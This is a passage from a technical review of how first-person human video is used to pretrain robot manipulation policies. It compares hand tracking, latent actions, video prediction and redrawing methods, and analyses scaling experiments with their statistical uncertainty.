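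Black and colleagues ran a similar test on π0.5 in 2025, using homes instead of single objects. They pretrained the model on their other robot data, then post-trained separate copies on recordings of wheeled robots from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every copy saw the same number of distinct samples, so differences in the amount of data wouldn't affect the comparison. They tested the copies in mock homes that were new to the robots, on putting away dishes and laundry, packing items into a drawer and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the copy trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves. Success at picking out a named object improved faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones.

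Two further copies skipped the broad pretraining and performed much worse, even though one of them had trained on the test homes. So "close to its training data" in premise 2 can't just mean the same surroundings. The variety that closed the gap to the test homes came from roughly 400 hours of robot recordings, which are the scarce kind of data.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, applied the same question to pretraining. They drew three subsets from AgiBot World, each a tenth of its size:

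- one contained a tenth of the scenarios, such as particular kitchen counters or dining tables;
- one contained the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the planned tests;
- one contained a tenth of the recordings from every task.

Three models, each pretrained on one of the subsets, were then adapted to the same four jobs with identical data. On real robots they scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model pretrained on the subset chosen for relevance scored lower than the one pretrained on the broad subset, even though a larger share of its recordings showed the skills the tests required (71% against 59%). With new objects, new surroundings or visual distractions, having few scenes reduced performance more than having few tasks.

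With the full range of tasks kept in, the average score also rose with volume, from 0.47 after 100,000 recordings to 0.58 after a million. But extra recordings also bring new object positions and lighting, so variety rose along with volume. The review *Physical AI* (2026) describes the advantage of variety over volume as the field's most consistent finding. It also calls for experiments that vary the two independently under a fixed training procedure, which few existing experiments do cleanly.

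Some kinds of variety in training data make a policy perform worse. Operators work at different speeds, so the data can contain nearly identical scenes followed by movements of quite different lengths. Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds and raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they would have gained from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. This may matter for commissioned video, which comes from thousands of people working at their own pace. According to *HubEgo-100K*, nobody has yet run a controlled test that varies the number of people while holding the hours of first-person video fixed.

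Nearly all this evidence comes from robots and hand-held grippers. One test on human video, summarised in *HubEgo-100K*, did not show the same benefit. With the number of clips fixed at 200,000, Long and colleagues found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone. This result deserves some weight, particularly as the summary comes from a data supplier that built its dataset around diversity and so had good reason to leave it out. It could mean that variety helps less when the recordings have no exact action labels.

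For robot data, abundance matters only as a way to get variety, so the conclusion should redefine the "most plentiful source" as the one that supplies the most new situations a policy can learn from. Having more hours of data makes a source more likely to do this but doesn't guarantee it. Hours are an especially poor guide for robots because, as *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* points out, successive frames from a robot's cameras are far more repetitive than web text.

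### Can a robot be pretrained at all?

*Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, the published version of a May 2026 talk in Edmonton, rejects the idea of covering rare situations in advance. It accepts that pretraining helps but denies that any fixed dataset, however varied, can produce general competence.

The argument starts from Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is far larger than the learner. No robot can store everything or work out the best action for every state. The world also keeps changing after training ends, as tools wear down, handles become slippery and users change their minds. A robot recording shows what happened when a particular body acted under a particular controller, so its value to another robot always depends on those conditions. The speaker concludes that a robot has to become competent by acting and learning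 from the results. Ten thousand easy successes may teach it less than one failure that a person corrects. Reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a robot improves by trial and error, would not close the gap either if every new object or layout needed its own round of training.

The talk reports no experiment showing that experience scales better than pretraining. It proposes one, in which a robot would face a long series of unannounced changes while evaluators measured how much worse it did than the best available alternative at each moment. Until somebody builds that test, both this claim and the one it opposes remain unproven.

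Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026) argues instead that robots lack a steady supply of new data. In this account, language models kept improving because, once developers had removed duplicates, nearly every newly crawled page contained something new, if only a new kind of typing error. Much of this material was worthless, and cleaning reduced one crawl from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. But new material kept coming, so the models could not rely on memorising. Vedder calls web crawling a "Novelty Pump" and describes robotics, which has no equivalent, as "science rich and data poor".

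If that is right, a model can keep learning from new material that other people produce, and some of what the talk attributes to missing experience is a lack of variety. Deployed robots are also a poor source of variety. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that useful work usually requires success rates of 97% to 99.9%, and that companies reach them by narrowing the job until the robot encounters little that is new, as at the packing bench in the table. Useful failures also become rarer as the policy improves. Xiaomi needed about four months to raise its success rate at inserting a nut from 90.2% to 98%. Homes are the main exception, since new situations keep arising there and a remote operator can take over when the robot gets stuck.

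The objection is partly right, because no recording made last year shows that a handle became slippery this morning. Vedder also expects that imitating recordings will not be enough, though the remedy Vedder proposes is reinforcement learning in simulation. It is therefore wrong to conclude from the abundance argument that the most plentiful source limits how well a robot generalises. At most, that source sets the level from which the robot starts to adapt.

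That starting level has risen since the talk. Vedder describes GPT-6 Astra as the first publicly released model of its kind to include both first-person human video and teleoperation data in its pretraining. Vedder also reports that it can control robots in basic tasks without further training, but credits the two sources together, so we can't tell from this result how much the more plentiful one contributed.

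## How can video that records no robot actions train a robot?

The argument for abundant data depends on developers being able to add whatever the plentiful source lacks. Human video lacks action labels, which researchers work around in four main ways.

| Route | Footage | What the model learns to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracking | Video with visible hands | The gripper movement that matches the hand's | Labelled examples for an ordinary policy |
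| Latent actions | Almost any video | The next frame, from the current frame and a short code | A code for each movement, which robot data later ties to motor commands |
| Video prediction | Almost any video, plus robot recordings | Future frames and the movement that would produce them | A policy that plans in pictures |
| Redrawing | Video with visible hands, mostly first-person | Robot movements, from images in which a drawn robot replaces the person's arm | Synthetic robot recordings |

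### Tracking the hands

The most direct method treats the person's hand as if it were the robot's. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in enough detail to follow a single frame through them.

Software first estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on each hand, including the wrist and fingertips. A two-pronged gripper has no use for most of these, so Wang and colleagues reduce them to a gripper's position, opening and angle. They blend the tips of the index and middle fingers into one imaginary fingertip facing the thumb:

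fingertip = 0.7 × index + 0.3 × middle

gripper centre = (thumb + fingertip) / 2

gripper opening = distance from thumb to fingertip

The line from the thumb to the imaginary fingertip gives the direction in which the jaws close, and the line from the wrist to that fingertip determines the tilt.

As an invented example, suppose a right hand closes on a cup, and the software records positions in centimetres to the right of, below and in front of the camera. The thumb is at (10, 5, 35), the index fingertip at (16, 5, 35) and the middle fingertip at (16, 7, 35). The imaginary fingertip is then at (16, 5.6, 35), the gripper's centre at (13, 5.3, 35), and the opening is 6.0 cm. If the centre is at (13, 4.9, 35) in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, and the opening is unchanged, the action label is "move 4 mm up and keep the jaws 6 cm apart". This label is paired with the image and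 an instruction, and used in training just as a teleoperation recording would be. People move faster than robots under remote control, so Wang and colleagues also slowed their footage by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the source.

Depth is the weak point, because a hand 35 cm from a single camera looks the same as a hand 8.6% larger at 38 cm. If the software overestimates the size of the hand by that much, it places the gripper 3 cm too far away. For a cup, the harm depends on the direction of the error. A gripper that closes 3 cm too high on a tall cup will still lift it, but an error of 3 cm sideways would knock over a 6 cm cup, because jaws that open to 8 cm leave only 1 cm to spare on each side. An error of 3 cm in almost any direction ruins a key insertion, because a key fits its lock with well under a millimetre to spare.

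Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by storing movements instead of positions. If the software makes the same 8.6% error in both frames, the 4 mm movement becomes 4.3 mm, which hardly matters. Errors that vary from frame to frame don't cancel. The team's software removes sudden jumps, but at 30 frames a second it never removes those smaller than 3 cm per frame. It then smooths the path over up to 21 frames, or 0.7 seconds. That suits a reach towards a cup, but it probably also flattens the small, quick corrections a person makes to find a keyhole.

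Hidden fingers and a moving camera add further errors. If the camera wearer's head turns three degrees, a motionless hand 35 cm away appears to move 1.8 cm. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* describes a tracker, HaWoR, that estimates the paths of both the camera and the hand, and fills in the hand's motion when the hand is out of view. Better recording equipment helps more, but it can't improve video that is already online. The people who recorded EgoDex, a public dataset, wore Apple headsets that measured their hand and finger positions during filming.

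For a robot hand with several fingers, software looks for joint angles that reproduce the person's hand pose within the robot's limits, a step called *retargeting*. EgoScale used this method. Even when the resulting motion is geometrically possible, the robot may still drop the cup. Some methods therefore track the object and accept any robot motion that moves it as the person did.

Developers sometimes work without hand labels. *Ego4D* has none that a robot policy could use, so *Ego Guidance* (2026) treats the *Ego4D* footage as video without actions. The next two routes also start from such video.

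### Compressing the change between frames

A *latent action* is a short code that a model invents to describe what changed between two frames. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, obtained such codes with a pair of networks. The encoder takes two consecutive frames and outputs a code z of 32 numbers. The decoder takes the first frame and z, and has to reconstruct the second frame. Training maximises

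E[log p(f′ | f, z)] − β D(q(z | f, f′) ‖ p(z)),

where f and f′ are the two frames, q is the encoder and p(f′ | f, z) is the decoder. The first term rewards an accurate second frame. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for codes that stray from a simple fixed distribution p(z). Gao and colleagues set β to one millionth.

The code describes movement because it is too small to describe anything else. Each frame is 320 by 240 pixels with three colours per pixel, or 230,400 numbers, while the code has 32, too few to store a picture. The first frame already shows the cup, the table and the wall, so the code is best used to record what moved. When Gao and colleagues grouped pairs of frames by the similarity of their codes, they found people and robots making the same movement in very different surroundings.

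The formula rewards any change that helps to reconstruct the second frame, intended or not. A turn of the camera wearer's head changes nearly every pixel, and a dog walking past changes more pixels than a thumb tightening on a handle. Such unintended changes are the main source of error. First-person footage limits this error because much of the motion comes from the wearer's own hands.

A robot cannot see the next frame before it moves, so to turn the codes into a policy, developers have to train the policy to work without that frame. LAPA, an early method described by Pai, Achenbach and colleagues in *mimic-video*, first trains a policy to predict the code from the current image. Developers then retrain only the output layer on robot recordings so that the policy produces motor commands. A later model, Being-H0.7, uses two branches during training. One compresses the future frames, and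 the other learns to match the result from the present alone. The developers then remove the first branch. According to NVIDIA, the model's developers trained it on 200,000 hours of first-person video and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Even the small robot share of a training set can therefore exceed the whole public supply of robot data.

DreamDojo is a simulator, not a policy. Given an image and a series of robot movements, it generates video of what would happen. Gao and colleagues trained an existing video generator on 44,711 hours of first-person video, nearly all of it crowdsourced for the project, with latent actions as labels. They then reset the layer that receives actions and retrained the model on recordings from a particular robot, with the real movements as input.

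They tested how useful the codes were on a humanoid robot that handled objects and made movements missing from its own training data. The scores below measure, in decibels, how closely the generated frames matched the real ones, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

| Labels used with the human video | Lab test | EgoDex test |
|---|---|---|
| No human video | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video without labels | 20.80 | 19.92 |
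| Latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Hand positions from gloves or headsets | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions gave 88% of the improvement that measured hand positions gave in the lab test, and 75% in the EgoDex test, so they are a good substitute for special hand-tracking equipment. But the whole improvement is small, since half a decibel is about 11% less squared error per pixel, and none of these figures measures how often a robot succeeds at a task.

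The gain from more footage was smaller still. Adding the 43,827 crowdsourced hours to the other 884 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 decibels on four tests. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so the extra hours added new scenes but no extra training. Gao and colleagues say the dataset has 2,000 times as many scenes as public robot data, but they count each of its 1.135 million clips as a separate scene. They also report 9,869 unique scenes, which is about 17 times as many as DROID has. The dataset's counts of unique scenes, tasks and objects match EgoScale's exactly, so the two probably share footage.

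### Predicting the video first

A video generator trained on web clips can already produce a plausible second of a cup moving to a coaster. What remains is to find the movement that would make it happen. An *inverse dynamics model* does this:

a = g(oₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where oₜ is the current image, oₜ₊₁ is the next one and a is the robot's movement between them. This is easier than choosing a movement from the current image alone. With only the first image, the gripper might go for the handle or the rim. Once the second image shows it closer to the handle, few movements of that arm fit.

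The generator learns from video that records no actions, while g learns from robot recordings that include the exact movements. *EVO-WAM* (2026) also uses recordings of failed attempts, because an arm that misses the cup still shows which command produced which motion. But g needs examples that cover the robot's range of movement, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) warns that models like g generalise poorly beyond their training examples.

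The generated video is the other source of error. NVIDIA describes a trial in which Google's Veo 3.1, without any training as a robot policy, received one image of a robot arm at a toaster and a prompt for video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and in the right order, but the lever never went fully down, and the two-pronged gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. An inverse dynamics model can't find commands for a hand the robot doesn't have, so developers usually train the generator further on video of their own robot.

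Pai and colleagues tested how much a robot's success depends on the predicted video. Their policy, mimic-video, pairs a video generator with a smaller network that outputs robot movements. When they gave this network information from the true future video instead of a predicted one, it succeeded almost every time in simulation, even with a generator that had no extra training on robot video. So the hard part, at least in that test, was predicting what should happen. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) likewise reports that a robot's success depends closely on the generated video, and that video without recorded robot actions helps with new tasks.

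Video generators like the one in mimic-video start with random noise and remove it in steps. In normal use, Pai and colleagues run only one step, then pass the network's internal activations to a second network that chooses the robot's movements. On average this worked better than completing the video, probably because a finished video contains mistakes that weren't in the second network's training data. It is also faster, although choosing each run of movements still takes about half a second on a data-centre chip.

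The reported tenfold gain in efficiency comes from LIBERO, a simulated test in which mimic-video needed a tenth of the action-labelled data to match the best result of a comparison policy built in the style of π0.5. With a single demonstration per task, mimic-video succeeded 77% of the time. The comparison is fairly careful, since both policies used the same kind of action network and the same data. But the comparison policy lacked the broad robot pretraining of the real π0.5, and each training update of mimic-video took about 69 times as much computation. The result also concerns learning familiar tasks from fewer demonstrations, rather than handling new tasks.

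Pai and colleagues trained the action network on 2 hours and 14 minutes of demonstrations so that a real pair of robot arms with many-jointed hands could stow a measuring tape in a box. The robot stowed the tape in 72% of attempts, against 22% with the comparison policy. The generator had also trained on 200 hours of video from robots, so the method still used scarce robot data.

Rhoda AI relies more heavily on web video. According to The Robot Report, the company pretrains its "direct video-action" model on hundreds of millions of clips, then uses a smaller amount of robot data to teach the model how predicted video corresponds to the robot's movements. The robot observes the scene, predicts the next stretch of video, converts it into movements, carries them out and looks again, all within a few hundred milliseconds. If the cup slides unexpectedly, the next prediction starts from its new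 position. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* puts the pretraining footage at "hundreds of years" and the robot data for a new task at as little as 20 hours. Two hundred years would be 1.75 million hours, more than all of Human-1M. These figures come from the company and its researchers.

### Predicting video and movement together

World-action models use the same idea in several ways. LingBot-VA, the model in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), predicts future images and then infers the movements that would lead to them. It also uses past movements to predict the next images. Its developers pretrained it on 16,000 hours of robot recordings.

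DreamZero generates video and robot movements together, without a separate inverse dynamics step. It starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters and is trained to remove noise from images and movements at the same time. Each constrains the other, so a movement to the left should come with video of the arm going left. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but generates none when the robot is running, which makes it several times faster. In simulation, it performed nearly as well as LingBot-VA without LingBot-VA's 16,000 hours of robot pretraining.

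In April 2026 DreamZero scored 1,750 on RoboArena, a public test on real robots, and π0.5 scored 1,622. DreamZero's only robot training data was the small DROID dataset. This is encouraging for web video, but the two models differ in size, design and training, so the starting model may not explain DreamZero's higher score.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LDA-1B*, gave each kind of data a different job. Their model learns to make four predictions from the current observation o and an instruction:

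- the movement a, as an ordinary policy does;
- the future o′ that would follow from a;
- the movement a that would lead from o to o′;
- the future o′ without any information about the movement.

High-quality robot and human demonstrations train all four predictions. Clumsy or poorly labelled ones train only the predictions that don't require copying a good movement. The 10,000 hours of human video without action labels train only the last of the four. LDA-1B predicts future features from DINO rather than future pixels. DINO is an image model whose output describes objects and layout and leaves out much of the lighting and texture. "Latent" in LDA-1B's name refers to these features, not to a code for each movement as in DreamDojo.

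That choice had a large effect. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, LDA-1B succeeded in 55.4% of attempts, while a version trained on the same data to predict compressed pixels succeeded in 20.0%. The difference is much larger than most gains from adding footage, which suggests that some human video looks unhelpful only because the training target makes poor use of it.

### Redrawing the person as a robot

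Hand tracking supplies a robot's movements, but the training video still shows a human arm, while the images the policy receives when it runs show a robot arm. Wang and colleagues edit the video to remove this mismatch.

After estimating the gripper's path, their software outlines the person's arms in every frame, erases them and fills in the background. It then chooses where to place an imaginary robot. It tries up to 11,025 combinations of position and angle for each arm, discards those too close or too far away, and favours places from which the robot could follow the path at about 65% of its full reach. A physics program calculates the joint angles and draws the robot from the original camera's viewpoint. Depth estimates determine whether each part of the robot appears in front of the cup or behind it. Filters remove impossible poses and sudden jumps, and a vision-language model checks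 that the robot still seems to be doing what the person did.

The team repeated this for 15 robots, turning about 1,940 hours of human video into 18,561 hours of robot data, roughly 64% of the length of 15 complete copies. The total is larger than all the public teleoperation data, but the only variety it adds is in robot bodies. Every kitchen, cup and task in it was already in the original video.

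Wang and colleagues tested the data by pretraining models on equal numbers of samples and then adapting them to 50 simulated tasks. Under ordinary conditions, success rose from 62.2% with robot data alone to 68.1% with an equal mix of redrawn and robot data. The gain was smaller when scenes varied randomly, from 50.9% to 53.5%, and largest with unfamiliar objects, from 29.3% to 39.6%. Success fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.3%, on the Franka, an arm that differed greatly from those in the training data, even though the software had drawn a Franka among its robots.

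Without any robot recordings, models pretrained on the unedited human video succeeded in 28.1% of attempts in the varied scenes. Redrawing the video with one robot raised this to 31.7%, and using all 15 robots raised it to 33.5%. Adding the unedited video back alongside the redrawn versions raised it to 37.3%. So the drawn robots helped, but the human arms were not much of an obstacle, and every version fell well short of the 50.9% reached by pretraining on robot data.

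The team also tried five tasks on a real robot, including inserting a screw. It had 20 teleoperated demonstrations for each task and about seven minutes of first-person video for each scene, showing someone handling the objects. Adding redrawn data, both in pretraining and from the new footage, raised success on the screw task by 13 percentage points over robot data alone. This is consistent with the problem with the key, because the exact demonstrations could have taught the last few millimetres of the movement while the human video taught the approach.

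Redrawing keeps every error in the hand tracking and adds new ones. The software that erases the hand may also smear the cup's handle where the gripper should make contact. A two-pronged gripper also cannot reproduce what the other fingers did, such as steadying the cup from below.

### What the pixels leave out

A video of a person lifting a cup looks almost the same whether the fingers press gently or hard. The sides of a paper cup may bend and give a clue, but a ceramic cup shows no visible change until it slips. No method can recover the contact force from the video, only estimate it from how similar objects behaved.

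Video also lacks touch. A person threading a nut feels it catch and adjusts before anything moves visibly. The video shows the adjustment but not the feeling that prompted it. Gloves with pressure sensors can record some of what the hand feels during filming, as in the RoboPaint project. Commissioned video could therefore include touch, though it would require more equipment.

The hand and cup also hide the places that matter most at the moment of contact, which are the fingertips behind the cup and the part of the cup they press on. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) measured how far this kind of gap persists as footage grows. They trained video generators on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person video. Each generator received a first frame and the person's recorded movements, then generated the rest of the video. The researchers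 compared the outlines of hands and objects with those in the real video, using 150 clips of people and places missing from the training data. A perfect overlap would score 1, but errors in the measuring software limit the best possible score to about 0.9.

When the generator also received a drawing of the person's skeleton, the fitted curves levelled off at 0.80 for hands and 0.57 for objects. A hundredfold increase in footage raised the object score by only 0.09. In one example, the hands were almost exactly in place, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape.

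Dong and colleagues suggest that missing information is partly to blame, since a single frame doesn't reveal an object's weight, stiffness or friction, and the hand hides its contact with the object. Their results suggest that the models are also partly to blame. A generator four times larger raised the limit for objects by 0.03, and a training method that concentrated on moving objects raised the score at 30,000 hours from 0.527 to 0.546. So the video probably contains more information about objects than current generators extract. How much more is uncertain, because the limits are extrapolated from fitted curves and all the footage came from a single collection method.

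Finally, human video doesn't show the motor limits of the robot that will do the job. A person can lift a full kettle at arm's length, but a light robot arm may not be able to. The filters in *Ego2Robot* check whether the arm can reach each position without hitting itself, not whether its motors are strong enough. Teleoperation data often lack touch readings too, but a successful recording proves that that robot could make the movement with its own motors and grip.

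### Which routes can use third-person web video?

Hand tracking and redrawing need visible hands, preferably close to the camera. Tracking can work on a cookery programme filmed from across the room, but its errors grow with distance. If the software's estimate of the hand's size changes by 1% between two frames, a hand 35 cm away appears to move 3.5 mm towards or away from the camera. A hand three metres away appears to move 3 cm, many times the real movement in the cup example.

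Redrawing also depends on the viewpoint. A robot usually has cameras on its head or wrists, but *Ego2Robot* draws its robots from the original camera's position, so a clip filmed from across the counter would show the robot from across the counter. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* describes a method called WARPED that rebuilds the scene and draws it from the wrist, but it requires a separate scan of the workspace, which nobody can make for a stranger's kitchen on YouTube.

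Latent actions and video prediction can work without visible hands. Genie, an earlier model, learned latent actions from unlabelled internet video, and the generators behind mimic-video and DreamZero learned from large amounts of web video. Such footage still needs preparation, because a cut to a new camera changes the whole image, and 32 numbers are too few to describe the new scene. The codes also capture zooms and bystanders, not just the movements a robot should learn.

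Most YouTube video can be used in training only through latent actions or video prediction, and neither method provides the exact movements a robot should make. More web video can improve a model's prediction of where a cup should go, for example, but turning that prediction into motor commands for a particular robot still requires training on recordings of that robot.

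## Do robots keep improving as hours of first-person video are added?

In 2026, five groups published experiments that kept a policy's robot training the same and varied only the hours of first-person human video that came before it. The robots usually did better with each increase in hours, up to a million. But the size of the improvement varied widely, and most of the tests used jobs the robots had already practised.

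### The first twenty thousand hours

Zheng and colleagues pretrained versions of one policy on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video from EgoScale. They then trained each version on the same robot demonstrations and tested it on a robot with many-fingered hands. The tasks included using tongs and drawing liquid into a syringe. Partial progress counted towards the score, so picking up the syringe earned a tenth of the marks. Average task completion rose at every step, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

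With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of first-person video, the model's error on held-out human video fell at first, then stalled or rose, which suggests the model had begun to memorise its training examples. With 10,000 hours or more, the error kept falling throughout training.

The lowest error each version reached also fell by about the same amount with every doubling of the hours. A logarithmic curve fitted the five points almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, the printed formula, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, gives a negative error once D passes about 3,000. A squared error can't be negative, so D probably isn't in single hours, although the paper defines it that way. Zheng and colleagues also found that this error closely tracked performance on the robot. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five versions differed only in their hours of video, and any two measures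 that both improve steadily with hours will track each other.

The project's best-known result is a 54% gain in average success over a policy with no pretraining. Zheng and colleagues obtained it with their full training method, which includes the short stage of matched human and robot recordings of 344 tabletop tasks. The experiment that varied the hours of video left that stage out, so it is a better guide to what the video itself contributed.

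### Up to a million hours

In August 2026 the startup Dyna Robotics tested a range of video hours that went fifty times higher. Its world-action model, DYNA-2, was pretrained on first-person video of people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, with no robot recordings. gmagazine summarises the company's technical report. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones and drew the same proportion from each source.

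Dyna first measured each version's error on 100 held-out hours of human video. It then had each version predict the movements in recordings of two-armed robots doing 39 tasks. Finally, it trained each version on robot data for 14 tasks, with at most ten hours per task, and scored the robots' performance.

| Hours of human video | Error on human video | Error on robot recordings | Mean score, 14 tasks | Fetching a drink | Untwisting a bottle cap | Turning a lockbox key |
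|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 58% | 10% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 83% | 40% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 83% | 50% | 90% |

The mean score rose by 8, 17 and then 8 points. Most of the last rise came from the lockbox task. If its 90% score counts equally towards the mean, it added 90/14 ≈ 6.4 points, and the other 13 tasks gained about 2 points each on average. On five of the 14 tasks, a version trained on less video did at least as well as the one trained on a million hours.

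The lockbox result may still be important. Using a key requires precision, and the share of DYNA-2's predictions that fell within a tight tolerance on human video rose by 51% between 1,000 and a million hours, while the average error fell by only 12%. Precision may therefore keep improving after coarser skills have levelled off, and some jobs may become possible only when it is good enough. But the lockbox was the only reported task that showed this pattern, so the result could come from a training run that happened to turn out well rather than a real threshold.

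Dyna fitted a smooth curve to the errors on robot recordings, but the error fell unevenly as hours of video were added. It fell by 3% in the step up to 10,000 hours, 29% between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and 6% in the step after that.

Dyna Robotics (2026) made stronger claims in its press release than in its technical report. In the release, it wrote that success in "high-precision manufacturing tasks" rose from 20% to 80–90%, and that performance improves with every added hour "without hitting plateaus". topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, traced the rise in success to a single manufacturing task. The release also lists 15 benchmark tasks, compared with 14 in the report, and 13 minutes of robot data for the bottle cap, compared with roughly 10. In an October interview, TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics*, co-founder Jason Ma was more cautious and said that general-purpose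 robots still need at least one or two breakthroughs.

Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and has released no model, code or data. Of the 39 tasks used to measure prediction error, 27 came from XDOF's public ABC dataset, so other laboratories could repeat that part with their own models. They can't check the 14 scored tasks this way.

### Familiar tables and altered ones

*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, describes two experiments to measure how the benefit of extra hours changes when the surroundings change, which neither Zheng and colleagues nor Dyna set out to do. Testers scored robots on familiar versions of each task and on altered ones, in which they rearranged the objects, swapped them for similar ones, or changed the tablecloth and lighting.

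In the first experiment, JD's researchers pretrained a policy on 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of EgoLive, their own first-person dataset of more than 20,000 hours, then gave every version the same robot training. Increasing the share from 10% to 100% raised the score out of 100 from 47.8 to 85.6 in familiar conditions and from 37.6 to 60.2 in altered ones. Both scores rose at every step, but the gap between them widened from 10 points to 25, so the extra video improved performance more in familiar conditions than in altered ones.

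The second experiment varied only the video used to train the part of the model that predicts how a scene will develop. With about 5,300, 13,000 and 53,000 hours of video, the score in familiar conditions was 83.1, 89.4 and 97.5, and the score in altered conditions was 56.9, 67.7 and 72.4. The researchers see no sign of a plateau, which is fair for familiar conditions, though a score of 97.5 leaves little room to rise. In altered conditions, multiplying the hours by two and a half added 10.8 points, but a further fourfold increase added only 4.7.

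*Open-HumanWAM* tested a wider range, from 100 to 50,000 hours, in simulation. After pretraining, each version learned 50 two-armed tasks from 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded at a plain, tidy table. It then attempted every task 50 times in each of three conditions. The first kept the same table, the second changed the backgrounds and table surfaces, and the third also added clutter, changed the lighting and raised or lowered the table by up to 3 cm.

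The pattern was the reverse of the one in JD's first experiment. In the version of the model that predicts future video before choosing a movement, adding human video left success at the familiar table between 87% and 89%. Success rose from 49.1% to 73.2% with new backgrounds, and from 21.5% to 42.9% with everything altered. The two results are compatible if video helps wherever there is room to improve. The simulated policy already scored 87.9% at the familiar table from robot demonstrations alone, whereas JD's policy with the least video scored only 47.8 on familiar tasks.

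The first hours of human video improved the policy far more per hour than later ones. With no human video, the simulated policy succeeded in 29.2% of attempts with new backgrounds. The first 100 hours added 20 percentage points, and the next 49,900 hours added 24.

The researchers also gave more training to the versions with more data, because models trained on small datasets quickly stopped improving and could get worse with further training. Each training step used 512 examples for the 100-hour version and 8,192 for the 50,000-hour version. They then reported results from the best saved copy of each model for each condition. The experiment therefore shows the best result they could get from each amount of video, and some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

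### How much could be luck?

On real robots, most groups run only 10 or 20 attempts per task. If a robot's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the measured rate will fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p in 95% of such tests. For a rate of 50% and 20 attempts, this is 22 percentage points either way. A robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts might really succeed anywhere from 28% to 72% of the time. With 10 attempts, the margin is 31 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts.

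*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* compares versions of a model pretrained on 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human video, with the same robot and simulated data throughout. Every version had the same number of training steps, with the smaller datasets repeated, which makes this the best controlled of the five designs. Each version attempted four jobs 20 times each: organising a tabletop, dealing cards, preparing fruit juice and picking up eggs.

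Average success rose from 50% (40 of 80 attempts) without human video to 65% (52 of 80) with all of it. The 95% margin on the difference is about 15 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or as large as 30 points. The consistent rise is more persuasive than the overall gain. Success rose with each of the four increases in video, and if video made no difference, the five versions would rank in this order about once in 120 times. A second score, which gives credit for completed stages, also rose with each increase, from 69.4% to 87.5%.

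The same arithmetic applies to JD's apparent slowdown in altered conditions, where testers made only 10 attempts per task and 4.7 points could easily be chance. The lockbox result is too large to be explained by chance. Even if Dyna had made just 10 attempts with each version, luck would almost never produce no successes with one and nine with the other. *Open-HumanWAM* used a simulator to run 2,500 attempts per condition, which cuts the margin of error to 2 points, but only for simulated robots.

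Giving a trained policy more attempts at a task shows how much its results vary by chance, but not how much they would vary if it were trained again. Two policies trained on identical data can perform differently if they start from different random settings. Zheng and colleagues trained each method twice for this reason, but two runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

### What ten times as many hours buys

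The table shows each result as points gained per tenfold increase in hours, which is the total gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the most hours to the fewest. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* is missing because its series starts from zero hours.

| Experiment | Hours | Conditions | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000–20,000 | Practised jobs | 30 → 71 | 32 |
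| Dyna Robotics | 1,000–1,000,000 | Practised jobs | 20 → 53 | 11 |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, whole policy | About 2,000–20,000 | Familiar | 47.8 → 85.6 | 38 |
| Same | Same | Altered | 37.6 → 60.2 | 23 |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, scene prediction only | About 5,300–53,000 | Familiar | 83.1 → 97.5 | 14 |
| Same | Same | Altered | 56.9 → 72.4 | 16 |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, simulation | 100–50,000 | Familiar | About 88 throughout | 0 |
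| Same | Same | New backgrounds | 49.1 → 73.2 | 9 |
| Same | Same | Everything altered | 21.5 → 42.9 | 8 |

The gains range from 0 to 38 points, but averaging them would be wrong because the robots, tasks and amounts of robot training differ, and some scores give partial credit while others count only finished tasks. Model design also matters, even within a single project. A second version of the *Open-HumanWAM* model, which chooses movements without using predicted video, gained about 16 points per tenfold increase in hours of video when tested with new backgrounds, and 4 at the familiar table.

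The two largest gains come from experiments that stopped at about 20,000 hours. Dyna's average gain over a much longer range is 11. This could mean returns diminish, but Dyna improved most in the middle step, from 10,000 to 100,000 hours, which doesn't fit a simple slowdown.

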